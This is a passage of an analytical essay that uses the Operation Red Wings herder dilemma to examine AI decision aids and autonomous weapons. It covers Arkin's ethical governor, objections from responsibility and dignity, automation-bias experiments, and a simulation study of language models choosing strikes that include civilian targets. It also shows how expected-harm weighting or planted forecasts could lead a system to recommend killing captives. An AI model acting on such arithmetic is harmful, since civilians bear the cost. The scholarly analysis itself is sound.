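Both *b* and *r* also depend on a deadline. They are the chances of discovery before the team can move far enough or get a helicopter, because a report that reaches the militia after the team has left does no harm. In Luttrell's account, nobody outside the team knew it needed a helicopter. SOFREP's *Operation Red Wings* claims that Murphy's team had told its operations centre about the compromise a little while before he called for rescue. If so, help may have been closer than Luttrell suggests, and a few hours of silence from the herders would have helped the team more.

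The SEALs had no measurements of any of these quantities. They knew that a helicopter had dropped them near a settlement, and a cautious man could have concluded from this that the militia was already looking for them, which would make releasing the herders matter less. He could also have concluded from the herders' refusal to answer questions that they were hostile, which would make releasing them matter more.

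### Judging the choice by its result

The attack is only weak evidence about which column of the table was closer to the truth. Suppose an investigator starts by thinking the two columns equally likely, then learns only that the team released the herders and the militia attacked. An attack had a 60% chance in the first column and a 95% chance in the second. The investigator should therefore raise the probability of the second column, in which the release hardly mattered, from 50% to 0.95 / (0.60 + 0.95), or about 61%.

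People usually judge a decision by how it turned out and not by what the decision-maker could have known, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to rate a doctor's decision to perform a heart operation that killed 8% of patients. People rated the decision more highly when they read that the patient had lived, although the doctor had known the same facts in both versions. Luttrell called releasing the herders the stupidest decision of his life after he had lost three friends, and nobody could expect him to ignore their deaths when he judged it.

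Results still provide some evidence. If patrols had released herders a hundred times and been attacked ninety times, a team leader who expected to get away would have been careless. A single result cannot show that a leader was careless, and the two other patrols that writers often compare with Murphy's add little.

In February 1991 Chief Warrant Officer Richard Balwanz led an eight-man US Special Forces team that hid beside a canal in southern Iraq to watch a highway. Children found the hiding place. Balwanz told his men not to shoot, and the children ran off. Later that day armed villagers and more than 100 Iraqi soldiers closed in. His team had a working radio, American jets bombed the attackers, and helicopters flew all eight men out alive. People often cite his restraint as an example of a good decision. Murphy showed the same restraint, and the clearest difference between the two cases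 is that Balwanz could call in aircraft.

A British special forces patrol, call sign Bravo Two Zero, had gone into western Iraq a month earlier, also with eight men. According to its leader's memoir, published under the name Andy McNab, a young herder spotted the patrol near its hiding place. The men could not reach headquarters by radio, fought off an attack and set out on foot for Syria. Three died, the Iraqis captured four, and one got across the border. They never captured the boy, so they did not have to choose between holding and releasing him. How the patrol was discovered is also disputed. Michael Asher, a writer and former SAS reservist who later interviewed local people, reported that a man driving a bulldozer had noticed the patrol and the boy had not.

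These three patrols cannot provide a base rate for what happens after civilians find a hidden team, because they are famous for having ended in firefights. A patrol that released a herder without further incident would be unlikely to become the subject of a book. To estimate *r*, an analyst would need reports from all such patrols, including the uneventful ones, showing what each team did, how long it stayed and how near the enemy was. Even then, if the true value of *r* were near one half, the analyst would need about 100 comparable releases to estimate it to within 10 percentage points in either direction.

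Estimating the difference between *r* and *b* is harder still, because each patrol shows the result of only one choice. Team leaders presumably release people who seem friendly and hold people who seem hostile. If the records showed better results for releases than for detentions, the reason could be that the people released were less hostile to begin with. A program that learned from those records would probably underestimate the danger of releasing someone hostile.

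### Weighing deaths or excluding an option

An optimising system scores the expected harm of each option and recommends the option with the lowest score. Suppose a designer counts each soldier's death as one unit of harm and each herder's death as *w* units. Suppose also that discovery means the loss of the whole team, and that killing the herders would hide the team just as effectively as holding them. Compared with releasing the three herders, killing them then adds 3*w* units of harm and prevents *n*(*r* − *b*) expected soldier deaths, where *n* is the number of soldiers at risk. The system recommends killing them over releasing them whenever 3*w* is less than *n*(*r* − *b*).

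With four soldiers and an added risk of 50 percentage points, killing the three herders would save an expected two soldiers. A system that valued herders and soldiers equally would not recommend it, but one that counted a herder as half a soldier would. If secrecy protected 200 soldiers, the expected saving would be 100 lives, and the system would recommend killing the herders even if it counted each of them as 30 soldiers. For any finite *w*, the weight the designer gives a herder's life, some number of soldiers and some forecast will make the system recommend killing. An error in *r*, the added risk, or false information that an enemy planted to raise it, could also lead to that recommendation.

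A designer might try to solve this by giving civilian deaths an enormous weight, such as counting each herder's death as a million soldiers' deaths. The system would then almost never recommend killing anyone, but it would be useless for deciding whether to hold or release the herders. If holding the three herders raised each one's chance of dying by one in 100,000, perhaps because one of them might fall in the dark, the system would count that added risk as 30 soldiers' deaths. It would release them to avoid this tiny risk even if the release was certain to destroy the team.

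A fixed constraint against killing captives avoids both problems, since no forecast can override it and the weights for the remaining options can stay moderate. The main objection is that the constraint applies no matter how many lives are at stake. Someone who thinks that saving enough lives would justify killing an innocent person will consider the weighted system more honest, because its designer has to state how many lives are enough. But a soldier's legal duty does not change with the number of lives, and a team in the field cannot check the forecasts that would be used to justify an exception.

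If the constraint only bars the system from recommending that the team shoot the herders, the system could still recommend tying them up and leaving them on a cold mountain, which might also kill them. If the designer forbids every action that could lead to a herder's death, the system has nothing left to recommend, since the militia might punish herders whom the team had released. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith described this difficulty for absolute moral rules in 2006. A rule against killing forbids almost nothing if it covers only actions that are certain to kill, and nearly everything if it covers any action that might. Setting a threshold between the two would again require estimating probabilities.

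Two rules could limit the problem. The first excludes any option that relies on killing a captive, and the system can apply it without estimating probabilities because it concerns the plan itself. The second caps the risk of accidental death for people the team holds or releases. To apply it, the system needs a forecast of things like the night temperature and how soon someone would find the herders, but part of that forecast is ordinary weather data, which is much easier to obtain than information about the militia's intentions.

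Within those limits, the system still has to choose between holding and releasing, and for that it needs *b* and *r*. A designer could avoid the forecasts by adding a rule that the team must always release civilians. The law does not require such a rule, and the rule would forbid holding the herders for a few hours even where doing so was safe for them and might save the team. If the designer keeps both options, wrong numbers can still lead to deaths. Suppose the militia knew nothing, as in the first column of the table, but the system used the figures from the second. It would put the expected loss from releasing the herders at 0.2 soldiers' lives when the true figure was two.

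## Whether the decision could be given to an autonomous weapon

The choice between holding and releasing the herders depended on predictions that nobody on the mountain could make well. Most of the debate about autonomous weapons is about the narrower decision of whether to fire at a person. Supporters think a machine could decide this better than a frightened soldier could. Opponents doubt it, and some would object even if the machine made fewer mistakes than people do.

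### The case for delegation

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is the best-known supporter of letting autonomous weapons make such decisions. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argues that machines could eventually obey the law of war more reliably than soldiers do, though never perfectly. His first reason is that a machine does not have to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether a man is reaching for a weapon may fire because waiting could get him killed. A robot can wait because, if the man is armed, the army risks losing a machine rather than a soldier.

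Arkin adds that a machine would feel no fear or anger, could combine data from many sensors faster than a person, and could report violations by the soldiers it worked with. It also need not share people's habit of fitting new information to what they already expect. Arkin says this habit is believed to have contributed to the American cruiser Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. But software can have a similar fault if an early label affects how it interprets later data.

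His evidence about soldiers includes a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10% of the soldiers and Marines surveyed said they had mistreated civilians, and 17% agreed that all civilians should be treated as insurgents. 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. Violations were more common among troops who had lost a member of their team.

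These figures show that soldiers' conduct could improve a great deal. They are weaker evidence that a machine would do better, because the survey counted needless damage to property and hitting or kicking people as mistreatment. A machine would have no motive to hit or kick people, but its most likely error is mistaking a civilian for a fighter, which the survey did not measure.

In *Robots in War*, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) also think a military robot need only perform better than people, not perfectly. They call this an apparently low standard, given how often soldiers break the law, but warn that programming a robot to follow the law may be harder than it sounds.

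David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, points out in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that aircraft without crews can usually stay over a target longer, which leaves more time to check who is there. He opposes a ban on autonomous weapons because he expects Russia and China to develop them anyway. He also argues that these weapons cannot be indiscriminate, since by definition they select their targets. This last argument fails because a weapon can select targets by a feature that civilians and fighters share, such as carrying a rifle.

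### How the ethical governor works

Arkin designed a program called an ethical governor, named after the device that kept steam engines running within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. It can allow the attack, change the weapon or the aiming point, or block the attack.

Before a mission, people write the rules as constraints. Each constraint records the rule's source, whether it forbids or requires an attack, whether the rule is active, and the condition, written in formal logic, under which it applies. The rule protecting cultural property, for example, forbids an attack if the system has identified a target and the target is near a cultural landmark. The governor keeps the rules of engagement for each mission in a temporary store and the law of war in a permanent one, which nobody can change without special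 permission from two people.

When the control software proposes an attack, the governor turns the sensor data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone", and runs a series of checks.

| Check | Condition for continuing | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The robot has authority to use lethal force, and a person has accepted responsibility | No attack |
| Identity | The system is sure enough of what the target is | Hold fire, and perhaps look again |
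| Prohibitions | No active rule forbids the attack | Block it and report the rule |
| Obligations | At least one active rule requires the attack | Hold fire |
| Proportionality | Some weapon and aiming point keep civilian harm within the limit | Hold fire |

The fourth check makes the design more cautious than the law. A soldier may attack a lawful target without orders to attack that kind of target, but the governor blocks the attack unless an active rule requires it.

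The prototype's proportionality check rated a target's military importance from 1 to 5 and civilian harm as none, low, medium or high. A level 2 target justified only low harm, and a level 5 target justified high harm. Arkin's team made up these values for the demonstration.

A companion program, the responsibility advisor, explains the operator's responsibilities before the mission and requires the operator to accept them explicitly. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that a message would also go to military lawyers for later review. He hoped this would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks. He did not know whether the Pentagon intended to use the design.

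Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated armed drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

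Both scenarios began after the drone had correctly identified the enemy. Arkin's team called this a major assumption of the research, and Arkin lists accurate identification among the problems still to be solved. The tests show that a program can apply rules about places on a map once people have been correctly identified. If a classifier labels a herder a fighter, the governor's later checks will treat him as one. Arkin later supported a moratorium on such weapons until they met his standard, but not a permanent ban.

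### Whether the law already forbids such weapons

Michael Schmitt, a law professor, and Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, argued in 2013 that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves. The general rules of the law of war ban a weapon outright if nobody can aim it at a specific military objective, if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires, or if it causes unnecessary suffering. Autonomy does not by itself create any of these faults. A weapon that attacks tanks in an empty desert or warships on the open sea could be lawful even if it could not recognise a civilian. Using the same weapon in a town might be unlawful, but that would not make the weapon itself unlawful.

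This is a good argument against the claim that existing law bans every autonomous weapon. It is a much weaker argument for using one in the Shuryek valley, where soldiers could not choose a place without civilians. A commander would need good evidence that the weapon could tell herders from militiamen.

Simmons (2016) defends autonomous weapons by pointing out that people have always used arms they could not call back, such as an arrow in flight or a grenade thrown into a tank. But unlike an archer, the user of an autonomous weapon has not chosen whom to shoot when he releases it.

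Recent fighting in Ukraine provides evidence that software can help drones hit targets, but little about whether it can choose them. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in March 2025 that software guiding drones through the last stretch of flight raised their hit rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The software kept a drone on course when jamming cut the pilot's connection, but the pilot had normally already picked the target. If the pilot mistakes a civilian for a fighter, the software makes the drone more likely to hit that civilian.

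### Whether software can judge

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, argued in 2012 that machines lacked three things they would need to obey the rule of distinction: sensors that could separate civilians from fighters, a definition of a civilian precise enough to program, and a general understanding of what was happening around them. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Abney and Bekey, 2008) gives an example of the third problem. A medic holding a knife over a wounded soldier may be about to save him, but a robot programmed to treat knives only as weapons could shoot the medic.

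The philosopher Peter Asaro made a more basic objection, also in 2012. He compared decisions to kill in war with decisions in a court, where a judge has to interpret the rules and ask whether they fit the case. He argued that a program that applies rules does not exercise this kind of judgement, and that states have a duty not to automate it. Arkin's proportionality table illustrates his concern, because someone decides before the mission how much civilian harm a class of target is worth, and nobody reconsiders that decision when the taxi appears.

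Clues that no designer expected can also be useful. Discover's *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?* describes an American drone crew that saw four men on a hilltop in eastern Afghanistan at 2 a.m. in August 2007. The men were well placed to ambush an American raiding party only hours away. The crew's commander, Colonel David Sullivan, was close to ordering a strike but paused when he saw two of them exercising. Whoever the men were, a program that looked only for weapons and positions would have ignored the exercise.

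The best reply to Sharkey and Asaro is that people often judge badly too, and that software has improved since 2012. Current image and language models can describe a scene and identify a man with a knife as a possible medic, so Sharkey's point about general understanding is now much weaker. His point about definitions still applies because lawyers disagree about whom to count as a civilian.

Another reply is that a machine does not need good judgement if it holds fire whenever the evidence is ambiguous. This would protect civilians, and the machine may not need to fire to protect itself. But in a valley where most evidence is ambiguous, it would rarely fire, and commanders who want results would have a reason to lower the threshold for firing, as Israeli officers reportedly did with Lavender.

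### Who would answer for a wrongful killing

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. Suppose a weapon that learns from experience kills people who have surrendered. Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they could not have predicted this and had warned that the weapon was unpredictable. It would also be unfair to blame the commander, who could not control whom the weapon attacked. Punishing the machine would mean nothing, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

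The strongest answer is that the commander did choose to use the weapon. An artillery officer who shells a village without finding out who lives there is responsible for the deaths, even though he did not pick the victims. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon in a valley where nobody has measured its error rate is similarly reckless. Arkin's responsibility advisor would record the commander's acceptance of responsibility. But signed acceptance means little if the commander has no way to judge the risk, and Sparrow would say that the programmers' warning had merely shifted the blame to someone with no more control than they had.

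Patrick Taylor Smith proposes a form of collective responsibility in *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (2023), a collection edited by Lucas, Syse, Helkala and Barrett. This could help with weapons made by many people. An army that accepts collective responsibility can compensate families and withdraw the weapon, but a court would still have to decide which individual, if any, to punish.

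Human decisions leave a similar gap in responsibility. A soldier who kills a civilian through an honest mistake has usually committed no crime, and the inspector general found no negligence in the Kabul strike that killed ten people. Sparrow's objection is strongest against weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict and weaker against simpler weapons with known error rates, because the commander then knows what risk she is accepting. A good record of the machine's data might also help investigators, who had only one American witness to the meeting with the herders after Red Wings.

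### Dignity and the ICRC's proposed ban

Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. He thought that a person who decides to kill should understand what taking a life means and be able to hold back, and that a machine without mortality or morality can do neither. This objection applies even if the machine makes no mistakes. The herders could at least speak to the men deciding what to do with them, while someone who matches a machine's target profile may have nobody to plead with.

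In the same collection as Smith, the philosopher Leonard Kahn replies that dignity is a disputed idea and that opponents have not identified a feature of all autonomous weapons that always violates it. Under the basic test he proposes instead, an action in a just war respects dignity if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes between combatants and civilians, does not target civilians, and keeps accidental harm to them as low as possible. A machine could pass this test by acting as a responsible soldier would, though Kahn leaves open whether any machine can act that way.

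Kahn's test omits Heyns's main concern, that a person should decide. But this demand is hard to reconcile with ordinary war, in which a gun crew may shell an enemy trench several miles away without considering any of the men in it individually. Few people think that makes the attack unlawful. A defender of Heyns could answer that the gun crew attacks a place it has chosen, while a targeting program sorts people by their traits. In April 2025, Human Rights Watch objected that autonomous weapons reduce people to data, and extended the objection to police use. The same objection applies when a person approves a strike because of a score, so it is a reason to limit some decision aids as well as autonomous weapons.

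In its 2021 position paper, the ICRC asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict or explain. It would allow others if they were supervised and their targets, area and duration of use were limited. Its reasons are partly ethical and partly practical. A weapon aimed at people has to recognise civilians and fighters who are surrendering or badly wounded.

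The main objection to the ban is that it could lead to more civilian deaths. CNA (2018), a non-profit research organisation that analyses American military operations, argues that if autonomous weapons put civilians at less risk than soldiers do, the legal duty to take feasible precautions might oblige a state to use them. The argument is sound, but it depends on a comparison of error rates, and no army has published one for autonomous attacks on people in an irregular conflict. Until an army does, the ban is the safer rule for places like the Shuryek valley. The case for the ban is weaker where only uniformed soldiers are present, although even there the weapon would have to recognise a surrender.

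### What people get wrong with a finger on the trigger

A less drastic proposal than a ban is to require a person to make the final decision to fire. CNA tested this idea against real operations and found that mistaken identity caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In these cases, people made the final decision to fire on civilians they believed were fighters.

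On 15 May 2011, American soldiers at a mountain post in Kunar, the province where Red Wings took place, saw four people who seemed to be digging on a nearby ridge. Militants had attacked the post every day for a week. The figures wore no headscarves, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon across his back. The soldiers attacked in what they believed was self-defence, killing one girl and wounding four. The girls, aged 6 to 17, had been cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and were using their headscarves to carry it.

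In February 2010, American snipers shot a man who climbed out of a ditch holding something after a firefight. The Afghan police with them knew the village and realised that he was a local farmer, but only after he had been shot. The police might have prevented his death if they had seen him first.

Nine days later, the crew of a Predator drone watched vehicles in Uruzgan province for about three and a half hours, suspecting that the people in them were going to attack an American special forces team. The vehicles changed direction several times and ended up about 12 kilometres from the team. Analysts watching the same video told the drone crew they had seen children, but the report never reached the team's leaders on the ground, who had to decide whether to attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicles and caused 23 civilian casualties. The pilots stopped when they saw people running in brightly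 coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wear.

The person at the trigger in Uruzgan could not have known what the analysts had seen. CNA therefore argues that human control has to cover the whole targeting process, including planning, studying normal life in an area, and sharing information. After a change of command in 2009, international forces in Afghanistan did more of this work before operations, so that troops had fewer decisions to make under pressure. Over time, the forces killed or injured fewer civilians. CNA found no apparent harm to the mission and no increase in the forces' own casualties.

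A weapon with automatic functions failed in a similar way in Iraq on 2 April 2003, when a Patriot air-defence system wrongly classified an American Navy jet as a ballistic missile. The operator switched the firing units to their operating mode without checking the available information about the aircraft, and the system fired a few seconds later, killing the pilot. An early-warning aircraft had identified the jet as friendly, but the Patriot system had not matched this report to its own track. Planners had also failed to set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes AI starting actions while people monitor them, which could put operators in a similar position.

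CNA's study shows that having a person at the trigger is not enough to protect civilians, but it does not show that removing the person would help. In Uruzgan, the last people in the chain were also the ones who stopped the attack. An autonomous weapon might have done the same if its designers had thought to program it to look for women's clothes. Irregular fighting among villagers is among the hardest settings for such a weapon, and CNA suggests starting with easier ones, such as underwater or in the air, where civilians are rare or easy to identify.

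### The girl with the goats

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes an encounter much like the SEALs'. In 2004 his sniper team was hiding on a mountain in Afghanistan when a girl of about five or six walked a slow loop around the team with two goats, often looking toward the men. They heard a chirping sound and thought she was whistling to the goats. They later realised that the sound had come from a radio and that she had been reporting their position. Taliban fighters soon arrived, and a firefight followed. When the team later discussed what to do if this happened again, nobody suggested shooting a child.

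Scharre points out that the law of war sets no minimum age for a lawful target. The girl was scouting for an attack, so the law allowed the team to shoot her. He concludes that a robot programmed to follow the law perfectly would have shot her, and he thinks that would have been wrong.

Under the ICRC's test, he is probably right about her legal status while she was reporting the team's position. But the team did not yet know about the radio, and a girl looking at strangers while herding goats is weak evidence of an attack. On that evidence, a robot that followed the presumption of civilian status should have held fire.

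A receiver that picked up her transmissions, together with software that could translate them, might have removed the doubt that protected her. A robot that fired whenever the law allowed would then have been more likely to kill her, because it would have had better information than the soldiers did.

The weak point in Scharre's claim is the inference from what the law allows to what a robot would do. The law permits attacks on people who take a direct part in hostilities, but it does not require them. A soldier who lets a lawful target go has not broken the law of war, though he may have disobeyed an order. So a robot could follow the law and never shoot a child. Arkin's governor would have blocked the shot unless someone had written a rule that required attacks on scouts without exempting children.

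Scharre's example still shows that somebody has to think of the exemption in advance. A designer who has read his book can forbid attacks on children, if the machine can recognise a child, but the next case may be a grandmother with a radio or a boy whose age nobody can guess. Scharre's team did not need a rule for the girl, because shooting her never seemed an option. Lin and colleagues note more generally that no set of rules can cover every situation soldiers meet, so armies leave many choices to the soldier's judgement.

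### A governor and a sensor on Sawtalo Sar

The governor would probably have spared the herders. Nothing identified them as fighters, so an attack on them would have failed the identity check, and a rule against shooting captives would have blocked it even if a classifier had misidentified them. The governor would also have protected the villagers whom Luttrell nearly shot the next day. This is an advantage over a frightened man with a rifle, although in both encounters the men held their fire without a governor.

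After that, the governor would have been no help, because a decision not to fire doesn't settle whether the team should hold the herders or let them go. Arkin's program includes one instruction about prisoners, which is for friendly forces to capture a target who has surrendered or is wounded. On Sawtalo Sar, the friendly forces were the four SEALs, who already had the herders under guard and were trying to decide what to do next. An armed robot alone on the mountain, unable to hold anyone, would have released the herders by default.

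Using an unmanned sensor instead of the team would have avoided most of the dilemma. If the Marines had watched Ahmad Shah's base with a hidden camera or an unarmed drone, the herders would have had no team to find. The herders might have found the camera and broken it or told Shah about it, and the Marines would have lost the camera and probably the chance to surprise him. Nobody would have had to decide whether to hold three people to save four others, and no rescue helicopter would have flown to the mountain. The larger force due to follow could still have been in danger if Shah knew it was coming, but its commanders could have called off the raid. However, a camera might not have found or recognised Shah among the trees, which was the reason for sending people.

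This benefit comes from removing the crew. It requires neither a weapon nor a machine that makes decisions, because people at a base could watch the pictures. Arming the sensor would bring back part of the dilemma, because its operators could kill the herders to protect the mission. They would have an even weaker excuse than the SEALs, since only equipment and a plan would be at risk. CNA asks how the law should treat an autonomous weapon that fires to defend itself, but does not answer.

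Removing the crew also leaves the fear of losing soldiers if the machine is there to protect them. The Predator crew in Uruzgan was in no danger, but the team it was protecting was. An earlier study cited by CNA found that drone strikes in Afghanistan caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of strikes by crewed aircraft. CNA blames the way forces used the drones, including a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing, and warns that the figure applies only to that time and place. It is still strong evidence against assuming that people who are safe make fewer mistakes. If an armed drone had been above the SEALs that morning, its operators would have had to weigh the same four lives against the herders' lives, with less information than Murphy had.

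## What decision aids can add, and how reliance on them goes wrong

A decision aid avoids some of the objections to autonomous weapons because a person still makes the decision. It could also have helped the SEALs with problems that no weapon can solve, such as talking to the herders or reaching headquarters. But people may start accepting an aid's output without checking it, and the risk is that the machine then in effect makes the decision.

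### Help before, during and after the encounter

Most of the help that the SEALs could have used is fairly simple.

| Step | Possible help | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a hiding place | A map of likely herding routes and what people can see from them | It needs recent data on how people use the mountain |
| Planning for discovery | An estimate of the chance that someone finds the team | The daily risk is mostly guesswork |
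| People approach | An alarm from sensors on the slope | Goats set it off too, and it cannot tell a herder from a militiaman |
| Questioning the herders | Two-way speech translation | It translates lies as well as the truth |
| Asking for orders | A reliable satellite link | Terrain can block it, and help may be hours away |
| Discussing the options | A reminder of the rules on captives | It rules out killing but does not choose between holding and releasing |
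| Moving away | Routes ranked by slope and cover | It does not know where the militia is |
| Reviewing the decision | A log of times, positions, messages and speech | The enemy can capture the device |

The planning aids might have prevented the dilemma. Herders in these mountains commonly take their animals to high pastures in summer. Planners could have combined satellite images of paths, grass and water with a terrain model to work out where people were likely to walk, and then looked for hiding places out of sight of those routes.

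Software can also convert a daily risk into a risk for the whole mission. If the chance of someone stumbling on the hiding place were 20% each day (an invented figure), the chance over three days would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A planner with even a rough estimate like this would treat discovery by civilians as likely, pack restraints and extra water, and agree with headquarters beforehand on what the team should do if it happened. A paper checklist could have prompted much of this preparation.

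In 2005, some American troops carried the Phraselator, a handheld device that played recorded phrases in Pashto and other languages but could not translate the answers. Modern software can translate in both directions, though it is usually less accurate for dialects with few recordings. With it, the SEALs could have asked who was expecting the boy at home, or told the herders which way to walk after their release.

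A log might have settled whether the men voted and how long the herders had been gone when the shooting started, though it would not have helped the team on the mountain. It would have had to be encrypted and sent elsewhere during the mission, because Shah's men took almost all of the team's gear.

### Facts and recommendations

Most of the aids in the table supply facts. An aid could also recommend an action, such as releasing the herders, but it would need the forecasts that nobody on the mountain could make. Its designer would also have to decide how to weigh the herders' safety against the team's.

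Facts are also easier to check than recommendations. A SEAL can use his binoculars to check an alarm that reports movement 200 metres down the slope, but if a screen recommends releasing the herders with 72% confidence, he has no way to tell whether that figure is right. An aid could list the options and what each one requires without ranking them. This would answer the main argument for recommendations, which is that tired men under pressure overlook options, such as walking the herders some distance before letting them go.

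Facts and recommendations are hard to separate in practice. When a map colours a village red to show past attacks, a soldier may read the colour as advice to distrust everyone who lives there.

Researchers can test AI-generated information and recommendations separately. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment in which trauma clinicians worked through 12 short cases. They had no AI support in three, AI-generated information in three, and both information and recommendations in six. Three of the 12 recommendations each clinician received were deliberately wrong, to show how bad advice affected decisions. An army could run the same kind of test with patrol leaders, using scenarios in which civilians discover the patrol.

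### What no aid could have supplied in 2005

No decision aid could have shown the SEALs what the herders intended. The herders may not have decided yet whether to report the team, and they could have changed their minds if a relative advised them to keep quiet or a militiaman threatened them on the way home.

Local allegiances were almost as hard to establish. Some people in the Shuryek valley sold information to warlords, while others risked their lives to shelter Luttrell. The US Army began sending social scientists to advise its units in Afghanistan in 2007, but even good research on a village's usual loyalties can't show what three particular people will do that afternoon.

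The third gap was the moral question of how much risk soldiers should bear for civilians, which more data about the mountain would not answer. The advice of an aid trained on people's opinions would depend on whose opinions its designers collected. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* reports an experiment in which people imagined commanding a military camp and decided whether to let in civilians fleeing from shelling. Civilian participants split about evenly, while about 80% of military participants refused. An aid trained on the military answers would usually recommend keeping the civilians out, and one trained on the civilian answers would have no clear recommendation.

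### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine, and both errors can kill people. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion. By its account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, and the crew rejected the identification.

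*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a large early experiment on both errors. The researchers tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

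People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this levelled off among those with the most knowledge. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence. But only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the experiment is weak evidence about experts.

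In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the trials analysed and the civilians in 9.0%. The researchers then looked only at trials with wrong AI advice, adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice performance, and estimated that cadets would follow the advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

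This is encouraging, but the experiment cannot show that military training caused the difference between the cadets and the civilians. The cadets were volunteers who earned a small amount of course credit. They took the test three years after the civilians and knew more about AI. None of them was an experienced officer working in danger. The test also measured only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they would stop watching a slope because an alarm had not gone off, which would be a serious risk for a hidden team.

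The two groups had almost the same rate of algorithm aversion, about 45%, but this figure may be unreliable. Kahn and colleagues say their analysis covers cases where the AI contradicted the participant. However, the 702 civilians each had five easier trials, about 45% of them with AI advice, which makes roughly 1,580 trials with advice, whether or not the AI agreed. The analysis includes 1,592 trials, so it may include some where the AI agreed with the participant. If so, someone who kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed would count as having rejected good advice.

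*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a much less reassuring result. In the first experiment, 135 participants carried out simulated drone strikes. Each participant saw eight images in quick succession, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random, and the participant could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

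Participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed, although it had told them it could be wrong. They were right in 72.1% of trials before hearing the robot's answer, but in 53.8% after it disagreed. If they had reversed right and wrong answers at the same rate, their accuracy would have fallen to about 46%, so they kept some ability to tell good advice from bad. Those who changed their answers had been less confident initially.

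The task probably explains more of the difference between the two studies than the participants do. The aircraft stayed on the screen with its distinguishing features visible, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of an image shown for 650 milliseconds. A patrol leader who is told that a herder is "militia" is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants, because even with the herder in plain view, he can see nothing that would confirm or refute the label.

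Advice can also change moral judgements. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command simulation. They then faced a fictional war and chose among five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. Sacrificing the soldiers would lead to about 6 million deaths in total, and sacrificing the civilians to about 4 million.

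After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer, with almost the same share for the robot adviser (20 of 41) as for the human (10 of 21). The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again, 16 of them back to their original answer. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed because the researchers kept asking. Still, advice to minimise total deaths seems to influence future officers, which matters because the same rule could lead a program to recommend killing the herders.

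Neither the West Point nor the Holbrook experiment used a working targeting system, a weakness they share with much of the field. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on how people rely on AI, found that most studies used novices and about a third simulated the AI. The two experiments show that overreliance can happen, but not how often it happens in a headquarters.

### Language models in simulated targeting

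A person who relies on an aid also depends on the quality of its advice. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, in 90 simulated air wars. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1.

Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In every simulation, six copies of the same model played fictional countries for 14 turns. On each turn, a country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five kinds hit military targets, and five hit dual-use targets, such as power stations and bridges, which serve both civilians and armed forces. The other five hit targets that Drinkall classed as civilian, including hospitals and refugee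 camps.

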